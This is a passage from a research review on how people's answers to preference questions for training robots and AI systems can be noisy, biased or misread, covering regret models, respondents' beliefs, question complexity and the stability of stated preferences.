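| Best possible total from the start, V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Reward within the clip, R | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end, V(end) | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

If people choose by partial return, they should pick clip 1 about 73% of the time, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. If they choose by regret, they should pick clip 2 more than 99.99% of the time. Most people would presumably pick clip 2. Because clip 1 contains only ordinary driving, a system that assumes partial return would treat this sensible choice as evidence that scraping a wall is better than ordinary driving.

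The problem also affects more ordinary tasks. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The clip of the robot walking away has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the other clip 98% of the time.

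Chance complicates the idea of a good decision. A robot that dashes through closing lift doors may get through and save a minute, but the dash could still have been a bad idea. Knox and colleagues' general version of regret judges an action by its expected result, so a lucky gamble still counts against the robot. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can push them one way or the other. (This is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to teach people to answer as the model assumes.)

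### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on answers from online workers, using an earlier version of the van game. Participants learned the rules in dollars, drove the van around practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was hard to work out. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise the best behaviour. The researchers point out that this assumption is weaker where people have less expertise.

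Of 143 participants, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules. Another 35, about 40% of those who passed the quiz, at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. Hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the game, so this preference was a glaring error that neither partial return nor regret easily explains. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers. One such error was enough for exclusion, so many of the 35 may have answered every other question carefully.

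Among the remaining participants, regret predicted the answers slightly better than partial return. The published cross-entropy losses, where lower is better, were 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 56%, so neither model predicts individual answers well. But the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, and some answers were ties, so both models might do better on an ordinary questionnaire.

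Knox and colleagues also estimated from the data how much each part of the regret formula counted. Relative to a weight of 1 for the reward within the clip, the value of the van's final position had a weight of 0.94, so people cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it collected on the way. The value of the starting position had a weight of only 0.53, when regret requires 1. People seem to have partly credited the van for starting somewhere good, which matches neither of the standards the researchers set out to compare.

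When the researchers trained the van on an initial batch of answers, it drove almost perfectly if the system interpreted the answers as regret, but did worse than a van that moved at random if the system interpreted them as partial return. Psychology is only part of the explanation, because partial return also has a mathematical weakness. Suppose one rule deducts a point for every step and another awards a point for every step, so that under the second rule the van should never arrive. The difference in total reward between two clips of the same length is identical under both rules, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them.

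Knox and colleagues then collected extra comparisons to help the partial return interpretation, including clips that finished after different numbers of moves. With enough of these answers, the van performed nearly perfectly under both interpretations, although regret still needed fewer of them. The experiment shows that the same respondents can seem useless or excellent depending on how the system interprets their answers.

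*SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between partial return and regret, notes that partial return is still the usual assumption. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many systems that learn from real people's answers assume those people judge by partial return. Partial return is simpler to compute because regret requires the system to work out the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers.

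Researchers can avoid the disagreement by showing complete runs. If two runs start in the same place, continue to the end and involve no chance, partial return and regret always rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates answers about whole trajectories partly for this reason. However, an answer about a whole run doesn't show which moment decided it.

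### What people think the robot can do

In regret, V is the best possible result according to the researcher, but the respondent may expect something else to happen after the clip ends.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Path A takes one step to the left, away from the treasure, and path B takes two steps. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer path A as a shortcut. If the grid doesn't wrap around, this person is wrong about the layout but still wants the robot to reach the treasure. A system that uses regret assumes the person knows the layout, so it infers that there is something valuable on the left.

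To solve this, they replace V(end) with the respondent's own estimate of what will follow, and learn that estimate along with the reward function. They prove that this can recover the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong, and they support the proof with simulated choices, but they don't test the method on people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, in which people respond to the reward they anticipate as well as the reward they have seen. In Marklund and Van Roy's chess example, a person may keep choosing clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because they expect this to lead to a win. A system that misses this could learn to treat capturing the queen as the goal.

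People's answers depend on their beliefs about the robot as well as their beliefs about the world. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car steers perfectly, but the longer road is better if it sometimes drifts. Two people with the same priorities can therefore give opposite answers, and both can be right about the car they have in mind.

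Their model uses the same formula as regret, but with the behaviour the respondent expects in place of perfect behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe option gives a reward of 0, while a risky option leads to a second decision that either wins or loses ten points. A respondent who thinks the robot will decide correctly 70% of the time values the risky option at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. One who expects 40% values it at −2. With β = 1, the first person picks the risky option 98% of the time and the second only 12% of the time. Under ordinary regret, the risky option is worth ten points for everyone, because the calculation assumes the robot will decide correctly.

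Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs about a car change their answers. They randomly assigned 259 people, recruited online, to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 randomly chosen pairs of driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error. The instructions said the answers would help improve a self-driving car, which encouraged people to think about what it might do next.

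People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed attention checks, and included only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence.

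Beliefs about a robot's ability probably affect preferences, but this experiment doesn't show that they matter a lot. People's written comments about the car were more negative after the crash video, which suggests that the video changed what they thought of its driving. But watching a crash could also make people care more about safety in general, whatever they think of this car, and the experiment doesn't rule out that explanation.

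It is unclear whether respondents should ignore the robot's limits. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a robot on a small grid with a cliff, and had a program label its paths under different assumptions about how often the robot moved at random. When the robot moved at random half the time, labels that assumed a perfect robot led to an average score of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for labels that assumed the right amount of randomness. For a perfect robot, labels that assumed perfection led to an average score of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for labels that assumed half its moves were random. But when 10% of the robot's moves were random, labels that assumed a perfect robot led to better scores than labels that assumed the right amount of randomness.

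Some respondents may use their answers to teach the robot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people often changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. "Which of these do you prefer?" is a different question from "Which of these should the robot do more of?", and most questionnaires don't make clear which one respondents should answer.

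### When the formula leaves something out

Respondents may also judge a robot's behaviour by features that the reward function doesn't include. The five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* watched clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, and often preferred the lower-scoring of two clips because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The task's official reward function depends only on how close the arm is to the handle and how close the window is to its open position, so it doesn't directly penalise jerky or roundabout movement.

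The volunteers could see both scores, so they probably hadn't misjudged which clip earned more. Their objection is also common, as half of the participants in Lyu and colleagues' interviews mentioned smoothness when explaining their choices between clips of the can-moving robot. The evidence from the volunteers is thin, because the researchers don't report how often people went against the score and describe only the type of comparison in which most did. But where people did go against it, the more natural conclusion is that the formula was incomplete.

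Majority voting cannot fix this kind of mismatch. If most viewers dislike a clumsy movement, adding viewers makes the majority more likely to vote against the formula. A system that learns β from the data may instead classify these viewers as careless, because their choices don't follow the only features it includes. Some of the crowd's apparent errors in Metcalf and colleagues' walker experiment may also be mismatches of this kind.

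If people's answers differ from an answer key 25% of the time, their true error rate could therefore be lower or higher than 25%. It could be lower if the key is a poor model of what they were judging, and higher because someone who misses a collision will still pick the right clip some of the time by luck. A flaw in the researcher's model is a less likely explanation for mismatches when the task states the priorities exactly and shows the whole route. Sukkerd and colleagues' task did both, and participants without an explanation still approved more than half of the bad plans.

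## How does the complexity of a question change the rate of error?

People make more mistakes when each option is better on some features and worse on others, even if one option is clearly better overall. Adding features leads people to ignore some of them and may make their answers less consistent. Adding options has had no clear effect on accuracy in tests of up to about seven options. Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys about consumer products and health care, because robotics researchers have rarely varied the complexity of their questions and scored the answers.

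A question can be complex in several ways. It can offer more options or describe each option with more features. The options can be close in overall value, or choosing between them can require giving up one good thing for another. The presentation can also be long or awkward, as when a person has to watch two clips in turn and remember both.

The earlier delivery robot example shows how closeness in score differs from conflict between criteria. A route loses one point per minute and three per close pass, so route B (12 minutes, no close passes) beats route A (10 minutes, one close pass) by one point. Suppose a new route, D, takes 13 minutes with no close passes, so that B also beats it by one point. B is obviously better than D, but comparing B with A requires deciding how many minutes a close pass is worth. The basic choice model, with β = 1, wrongly predicts 73% correct answers to both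 questions.

### Frequent errors and expensive errors

One solution is to let β, the consistency parameter, depend on the question:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c) × (R(B) − R(A))))

Here c is some measure of the question's complexity. If β falls as c rises, people pick the better option less often, even though it is better by the same amount.

People also often pick the worse of two routes when the routes have nearly the same value, even if β stays the same, but they lose very little by it. The table shows the formula's predictions for the delivery robot. Each minute of delay takes one point off a route's value, so the average loss is in minutes of delay, or their equivalent in close passes.

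| Gap between the routes | β | Chance of picking the worse route | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 1 point | 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 4 points | 1 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 31% | 1.24 |

The near-tie in the top row produces the most errors but the smallest loss, about three seconds per question. In the bottom row, the respondent is so overloaded that β has dropped to 0.2. They make fewer errors than a respondent facing the near-tie but lose over 20 times as much.

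Overload also makes a system that assumes a fixed β learn too much from mistakes, as described earlier. If one set of weights favours the first route by four points and another favours the second by four points, a wrong answer is evidence for the wrong weights at odds of about 55 to 1 when the system assumes β = 1, but only about 2 to 1 when it assumes β = 0.2.

### Measuring complexity with entropy

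To use this model, researchers need a number for complexity. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If p is the predicted probability that a person will choose a given option, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the options and the logarithm is the natural one. A question on which people should split 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69. A 90/10 question has an entropy of 0.33, and a question with a certain answer has an entropy of zero. With seven equally attractive options, entropy reaches 1.95. It therefore rises both when options get closer in value and when there are more of them.

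Swait and Adamowicz then let β depend on entropy:

β = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

The two θs are estimated from the data. The squared term allows β to fall and then rise, or the reverse. The model was applied to ten sets of choices, four from real life (such as yogurt purchases and commuting in São Paulo) and six from surveys. Entropy had a significant effect on noise in eight of the ten. In four of these, choices were noisiest at middling levels of entropy, and in the other four, noise fell steadily as entropy rose. Noise never rose steadily with entropy, though one might have expected it to.

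In a survey about orange juice, β is about 0.4 when entropy is 0.54 and about 1.8 when entropy is 1.25, based on the published coefficients and setting β to 1 for a question with an obvious answer. Even with the higher β, a careful person will often miss the best juice on the hardest questions, because the four juices are nearly equal in value.

Three years earlier, Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, had found the opposite shape. Across six pooled surveys, noise was lowest when entropy was around 1.0 and higher on either side. The effect was small. According to the pooled coefficients, β was about 15% higher at its peak than for an obvious question, which would raise a 73% chance of a correct answer to 76%.

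The main difference was how they calculated entropy. In 1996 they gave every feature equal weight, and in 1999 they estimated the weights from people's choices. Both papers include a survey in which moose hunters chose between hunting areas, and the answers are almost certainly the same, because the basic choice model fits the data equally well in both. With equal weights, noise was lowest at intermediate entropy, although neither coefficient was significant by itself, while with estimated weights, noise fell across the whole range as entropy rose. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how entropy is measured, even though limited tests in 1996 had suggested that the choice of weights hardly mattered.

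A more basic weakness of entropy is that it depends only on the overall values of the options. Choosing between B and D has the same entropy (0.58) as choosing between B and A, even though one question can be answered at a glance and the other takes thought.

The 1999 model also assumes that everyone has the same priorities. If one person minds close passes a lot and another barely minds them, they will give opposite answers about A and B. Both answers are correct, but the model treats the disagreement as noise. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that differences in taste may explain some of the effect they attribute to complexity.

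### Options, features and conflict

Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, varied different kinds of complexity separately. They asked 909 yogurt eaters on a Dutch consumer panel to answer 16 questions each about imaginary yogurts. In the first eight questions, everyone chose between two yogurts with seven features, including price, fat and fruit content. For the last eight, the researchers randomly assigned people to groups that saw different numbers of yogurts or features, or larger differences between the yogurts. People could always choose to buy nothing, so they had three to seven options.

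The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Choice accuracy is how often people pick the best option, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Value accuracy is how much value people get from their choices, on the same scale. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 points, and someone picks each of the top two half the time. Their choice accuracy is 0.25, but their value accuracy is 0.86, because the second-best option is nearly as good as the best.

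Conlon and colleagues measured the size of a question by counting the mental steps needed to find the best option with certainty. The count ranged from 17 for two yogurts with three features to 125 for six yogurts with seven. The number of steps had no significant effect on either kind of accuracy. Accuracy was significantly higher when the options were further apart in value and when their strengths lay in the same features.

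This evidence that question size doesn't matter is weaker than it sounds. The estimates are imprecise enough that choice accuracy could fall by about 0.15 between questions with two yogurts and questions with six. The main result also describes a person with average preferences. In a repeat of the analysis for 500 simulated people with varied preferences, larger questions significantly reduced choice accuracy for 41% of them.

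The study also had no answer key. The researchers calculated accuracy from the choice model, in which a bigger gap makes people more accurate by definition. The finding about closeness therefore follows partly from the model.

The count of mental steps also combines options and features, which seem to have had opposite effects. The researchers published a separate estimate of β for every question, and averaging these by group gives the following:

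| Questions | Yogurts | Features | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, everyone | 2 | 7 | 1.08 |
| Second half, no change | 2 | 7 | 1.08 |
| Second half, fewer features | 2 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Second half, one yogurt a worse copy of another | 3 | 7 | 1.58 |
| Second half, more yogurts | 4 | 7 | 1.58 |
| Second half, most yogurts | 6 | 7 | 1.45 |
| Second half, larger differences | 2 | 7 | 0.85 |

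With two yogurts, people were more consistent when there were three features (β = 1.53) than when there were seven (β = 1.08). At these values, people choose an option that is better by one unit 82% and 75% of the time, respectively. But people were more consistent with four or six yogurts than with two. A straight line relating accuracy to the number of mental steps would miss both effects, because β was high for both the smallest and the largest questions.

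Conlon and colleagues suggest that people try harder when they can see that a question is large. That could explain why extra yogurts did not increase errors, but not why extra features did. The β for larger differences may be low because the model assumes that each extra percentage point of fat matters as much as the last, and people may not feel that way.

Other studies of size also disagree. In *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010) gave different British respondents questionnaires of different complexity, and some of the more complex ones produced less noise. But Mazzotta and Opaluch, whose work Swait and Adamowicz cite, found that noise increased with complexity, which they measured by counting the features on which the options differed. Adding such features often adds conflict too, so the studies probably disagree partly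 because they measure complexity differently.

Complexity may bias people's answers as well as add noise. *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models* (2012) reports that it changes people's decision strategies and the values that researchers estimate from their choices. Collecting more answers to the same complicated questions won't correct a bias in those estimates.

### The best evidence is about conflict

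Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that difficulty depends on the gap in value relative to how different the options are. One of their examples involves phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| X | $11 | $3.45 |
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 |
| Z | $32 | $1.60 |

For someone who uses about 11.4 gigabytes a month, X and Z both cost roughly $50 and Y costs about $62, so X and Z are better than Y by almost the same amount. But X is obviously better, because it charges a dollar less per gigabyte and only five cents more per month. To see that Z is better, a person has to weigh a much higher fee against much cheaper data.

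The same idea applies to the delivery routes. One simple measure of how different two routes are is the sum of their point differences on each feature. A and B differ by two points on time and three on close passes, for a total of five, but the gap between them is only one point. Dividing the gap by the total gives a ratio of 0.2. B and D differ only by one point on time, so their ratio is 1, the highest possible. A model based on this ratio predicts more errors when people compare A with B, even though the gap is one point in both comparisons.

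Shubatt and Yang tested their measures on large sets of choices between products, gambles and payments at different times. When people saw the same question again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the trade-offs were the most difficult than if they were the easiest. The product choices used assigned values, so the researchers could also identify mistakes, which were more common when the trade-offs were difficult. Closeness in value and differences in taste could not fully explain the results. This is the best evidence that complexity itself causes errors, although none of the choices involved robots.

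In their model, conflict makes a choice between two options noisier without favouring either one, but with more options it can cause systematic errors. Suppose a system adds route D to the choice between routes A and B. If D is clearly worse than B but hard to compare with A, its presence can make B look better, which is called a decoy effect. The model also predicts a systematic error when people value an option against a list of amounts. If a questionnaire asks how many minutes of delay somebody would accept to avoid a close pass and offers choices from 0 to 20, people who find the comparison hard will tend to give answers too near the middle.

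### What people stop looking at

When a question has many features, people may not look at some of them. Two laboratory experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants, tracked eye movements as people chose between products. Participants ignored some features and sometimes entire options. They ignored more features when choosing between four products than between two, which suggests that extra options can be harmful even when they don't reduce accuracy.

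In *Lost in the crowd*, Spinks and Mortimer (2016) tracked the eye movements of 32 people at an Australian university as they chose between a conventional and a complementary medicine for insomnia or joint pain. The number of features describing each medicine ranged from three to eight. Half started with the simplest question and half with the most complex.

| Features | Looked at every feature for at least one medicine |
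|---|---|
| 3 | 88–100% |
| 4 | 78–100% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 50–53% |

Part of this fall occurs simply because more features give people more chances to miss one. If people missed each feature 8% of the time regardless of how many there were, about half would see all eight and 78% would see all three. But nearly everyone saw all three, so people did become more likely to miss any given feature as the number grew. The steepest drop came between four and five features, when the researchers began to show information on a realistic product label, so layout may explain some of the effect.

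People missed some important information. In one question with six features, 31% of people never looked at the warning on the label, and about 16% on average missed the price. People also looked at more information in some questions than in others, so a researcher couldn't fix the problem by finding out just once which features each person ignores.

Some of this inattention is harmless, since a person who would never buy complementary medicine has no need to read its label. But people can look at a feature without thinking about it, so eye-tracking may also underestimate how much they ignore. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review, cites research in which people used up to 20% more of the information about features when their choices had real consequences than when the choices were imagined.

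### Finding a question hard and getting it wrong

Health researchers often ask people to compare long descriptions of treatments or illnesses. Pearce, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, reviewed 75 studies that considered whether people understood such questions. On average, the questionnaires had 11 questions and described each option by six features. The review cites evidence that difficult questions can lead people to simplify their decisions, skip answers, opt out, or refuse to trade one feature against another.

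In a survey for a *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, a questionnaire on quality of life with cancer, 67% of respondents found it difficult or very difficult to choose between two states of health. When asked how they chose, 44% said they focused on the aspects highlighted in yellow, and 18% said they focused on just a few aspects. *German value sets for the EORTC QLU-C10D*, from a similar project, reports that almost half of respondents found the choices difficult. Leaving these respondents out hardly changed the results, as the values estimated with and without them had a correlation of about 0.95.

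Finding a question hard is therefore a weak sign of a bad answer. A conscientious person may find a trade-off difficult because they have noticed both sides of it. Some shortcuts are also harmless. If the highlighting marks the features on which two options differ, people can save effort by concentrating on it without missing anything that could affect their choice. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, an unfinished paper, common measures of complexity did not fully explain how difficult respondents rated each choice.

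Other shortcuts do distort answers. *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment* describes earlier research in which people treated risks of 10%, 30% and 50% as simply low, medium and high. Those risks are evenly spaced, so the shortcut causes little distortion. But if a robot's routes had collision risks of 1%, 2% and 20%, the same shortcut would make the step from 1% to 2% seem as serious as the step from 2% to 20%.

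When questions have known correct answers, people answer the harder ones less accurately. In *Effects of Information Visualization on Older Adults’ Decision-Making Performance*, 23 people aged 66 to 80 picked insurance plans to meet stated requirements. Their average score was 8.87 on the easy tasks and 6.30 on the hard ones. A colour-coded display helped somewhat, and people scored 8.13 with it compared with 7.00 with a plain table. *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* also reports strong effects of difficulty and age on accuracy.

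The length of a questionnaire has less predictable effects. In one of the surveys that Swait and Adamowicz analysed in 1996, people weighed wilderness protection for caribou against jobs and taxes. They seemed to learn quickly, but tired after three or four questions. In the orange juice survey, answers kept getting more consistent as people worked through 16 questions. Among Conlon and colleagues' yogurt eaters, the group whose questions stayed the same was as consistent in the second half as the whole sample had been in the first. A fixed limit on the number of questions would therefore suit some topics much better than others.

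### How much of this applies to robots?

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared different ways of teaching a machine. They recruited 144 people online. Half taught a simulated spacecraft to land on the moon, and the other half taught a system to caption images. Everyone tried four kinds of interaction, which for the spacecraft were:

- landing it themselves with the keyboard;
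- giving a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down;
- choosing the better of two videos;
- marking the best part of one video with a slider.

People rated marking the best part as the most mentally demanding in both tasks. They also found it the most frustrating and took the longest to do it. In the spacecraft task, choosing between two videos took longer than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people rated it as more demanding and were less confident in their answers. Yet choosing between videos was their second favorite overall, after flying the spacecraft themselves.

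The results of an objective test of mental load differed from participants' own ratings. During each interaction, participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, on the theory that people react more slowly when they are busy thinking. In the image task, people reacted fastest while marking the part of the image that justified a caption, which they had rated as the most demanding interaction. Koppol and colleagues suggest that spending longer on this interaction may have affected people's reactions.

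The study measured mental load and confidence but not accuracy, so it doesn't show which interaction produces the best answers. It also used only the simplest version of each interaction. People may be fairly comfortable choosing between two short videos, but they could be much less comfortable ranking six.

No robot study appears to have varied the number of features in a preference question, held the gap in value constant, and scored people's answers. Of the studies already described, Shaikh and Goodrich's varied task difficulty, but participants set priorities with the route in view instead of choosing between finished options. Lyu and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of clip, so their study didn't test whether people overlook less when there are fewer features.

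The effect of conflict probably carries over, because a choice between a quick route and a considerate one has the same structure as a choice between phone plans. The exact curves don't carry over, because β depends on the units of the reward function. It's uncertain whether the effect of extra features carries over. A product survey lists every feature in words, while a person watching a clip has to notice that the robot sped up or came too close, so they could be more likely to miss each extra feature. But people may also take in a whole movement at a glance, without combining its features one by one.

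The number of options is a smaller concern, since most preference questions about robots offer only two. But these questions can still be very hard if each option is long and involves several trade-offs.

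## Do answers about imagined situations hold up when people are asked again or face the real thing?

Someone can read a simple question carefully, answer it honestly, and still answer differently ten minutes later or want something else when they encounter the real robot. When a survey repeats a question, a fifth or more of people often change their answer, though many of them were neither careless nor dishonest. Imagined and real choices usually agree on what people want and what they want to avoid, but agree much less on how much of one thing people will give up for another. Most of this evidence comes from economics and health care. The studies of machines are small, and none of those described below asked the same people to imagine a machine's behaviour and then experience it.

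### Repeated questions and dominated options

Health researchers often check answers in a choice experiment by asking one question twice and by including a question with a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative on at least one feature and better on none. Laba, Brien and Jan (2012), in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, used both checks in a survey of 161 Australians. People imagined taking two long-term medicines and chose which one they would rather keep taking. The descriptions covered eight features, such as side effects, cost and the risk of an early death. When the question was repeated, 77% of people gave the same answer, close to the 79% that Lyu and colleagues found for plain videos of a robot arm. In the Australian survey, 91% avoided the dominated medicine.

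These pass rates include some lucky guesses, because a person who clicks at random passes a two-option check half the time. If the 9% who chose the dominated medicine were all clicking at random, roughly another 9% probably clicked at random and passed.

The 77% is harder to interpret because very different groups of people could produce it. Perhaps 54% of people had firm preferences and always repeated their answers, while the other 46% chose at random each time. Or perhaps everyone had a preference and picked the medicine they preferred 87% of the time. A researcher would trust the answers much more in the second case. The dominated-option check makes the second case more likely, because if 46% of people had chosen at random on every question, about 23% would have picked the dominated medicine.

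Random utility theory, the standard theory behind choice experiments, allows for changed answers. It treats the value of an option as the sum of a stable part and a part that varies from moment to moment, for example with mood or with which detail a person notices. People choose the option with the higher total at that moment, so a changed answer about two options with similar stable values need not be a mistake.

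Laba and colleagues gave this as one reason for keeping everybody's answers. When they also tried removing the people who chose the dominated medicine, the estimated weights did not change. Removing those who failed the repeated question made the estimates less precise but did not change the relative importance of the features.

Other researchers do use these checks to remove respondents. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested how well this works by including both checks in four new surveys. A good check needs high sensitivity, meaning it catches most of the poor respondents, and high specificity, meaning it lets most of the good ones through. Jonker and colleagues concluded that both checks are "unreliable screening tests".

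The delivery robot example shows why. Suppose 100 people answer a survey, 10 of them click at random, and the other 90 have the priorities described earlier, with β = 1. Repeating the close choice between routes A and B will flag about five random clickers and 35 honest respondents. Repeating the easy choice between A and C will flag only about three honest respondents, but it will still miss half of the random clickers.

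A statistical alternative called the root likelihood test did considerably better in all but one of the situations that Jonker and colleagues examined. It uses all of a person's answers and requires no extra questions. A choice model assigns a probability to each answer the person gave, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. On two-option questions, someone who clicks at random scores about 0.5, while someone whose answers had probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.74.

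However, the test depends on the model being right. If the model leaves out something people care about, they can look careless, as with the clumsy robot movements described earlier. Jonker and colleagues also used a choice model as the benchmark for their comparison, which may have favoured a test based on such a model.

### Was there a preference to report?

Random utility theory assumes that a stable preference underlies the changing answers. Many psychologists think instead that people often construct their preferences as they are questioned, from whatever considerations come to mind. This seems likely for many questions about robots. Few people have considered how many minutes of delay they would accept to keep a delivery robot at a distance, so most have no ready answer.

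*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have put too much effort into combining people's answers and too little into finding out whether the answers express preferences at all. It cites older findings that people sometimes choose one option but rate the other higher, and that they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. It also cites Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with their answers to the same questions at another time. Psychologists call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

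Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two collections of people's ratings for chatbot research. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 136 (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But in about half of those 136 cases the chatbot's replies were not identical, so the different scores may have been deserved.

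The researchers then narrowed the 136 cases to 44 in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were the same. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the first as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classified the second as a constructed preference because someone could reasonably see the reply as balanced one day and evasive another. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four cases of apparent confusion about the task and one genuine but unsettled opinion.

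The 57% figure applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores disagreed. The 25 cases they classified as having no preference behind them are less than 4% of the 683 pairs they started with. The classification also relied on their own judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. People who have no opinion about a chatbot's greeting may still have a firm one about a robot brushing past them.

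In the second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. The researchers treat this as an effect of wording, though a person who didn't understand the technical terms might have missed the danger.

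For four other pairs, the researchers judged one request clearly more harmful. People's scores put these requests in the wrong order by more than 15 points in only 8% of comparisons. People were fairly good at recognising which request was worse, even though their scores for equally harmful requests could vary a lot.

### Do unstable answers average out?

Individual answers can be unstable while their average stays stable, because random changes tend to cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many constructed preferences. They note that a person who chooses one option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that it can be reasonable to train a system on it.

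People with no preference at all also do little damage to the overall direction. Suppose one fifth of the answers about delivery routes come from people tossing coins, and the rest come from people with β = 1:

| Comparison | True gap | Share choosing the better route, without coin-tossers | With coin-tossers | Gap a system would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 point | 73% | 68% | 0.8 points |
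| C over A | 4 points | 98% | 89% | 2.0 points |

People still choose the better route more often in both cases. But random answers shrink the large gap much more than the small one, so a system that doesn't account for them will misjudge how strong people's preferences are. Collecting more answers won't correct this if the share of random answers stays the same.

Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent answers in their data are skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

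This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the inconsistent raters were wrong. Part of the pattern may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 will rarely give two scores 15 points apart, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent. Removing any large group of raters would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting answers this way would improve a trained system.

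Averaging seems to have worked well in the Australian medicines study, since the weights hardly changed when Laba and colleagues removed people who failed the checks. But their model predicted only 58% of choices, even though it allowed priorities to differ from person to person. A stable average may be enough for a hospital that wants one policy for all its delivery robots, but it is much less useful for a robot that has to suit one household.

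### When the choice becomes real

Hypothetical bias is easiest to measure with money, because economists can ask some people what they would pay for a product and ask others to actually pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 results from 87 studies, reports that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a smaller gap, with a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35 across 83 results from 28 studies.

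Some of the difference may come from how researchers summarise the results. Murphy and colleagues found that a few ratios were far above the rest. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the mean would be 3.1. A typical survey may therefore be only moderately wrong, while a few are wrong by a lot. How familiar people are with the task also partly predicts the size of the gap, according to *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012).

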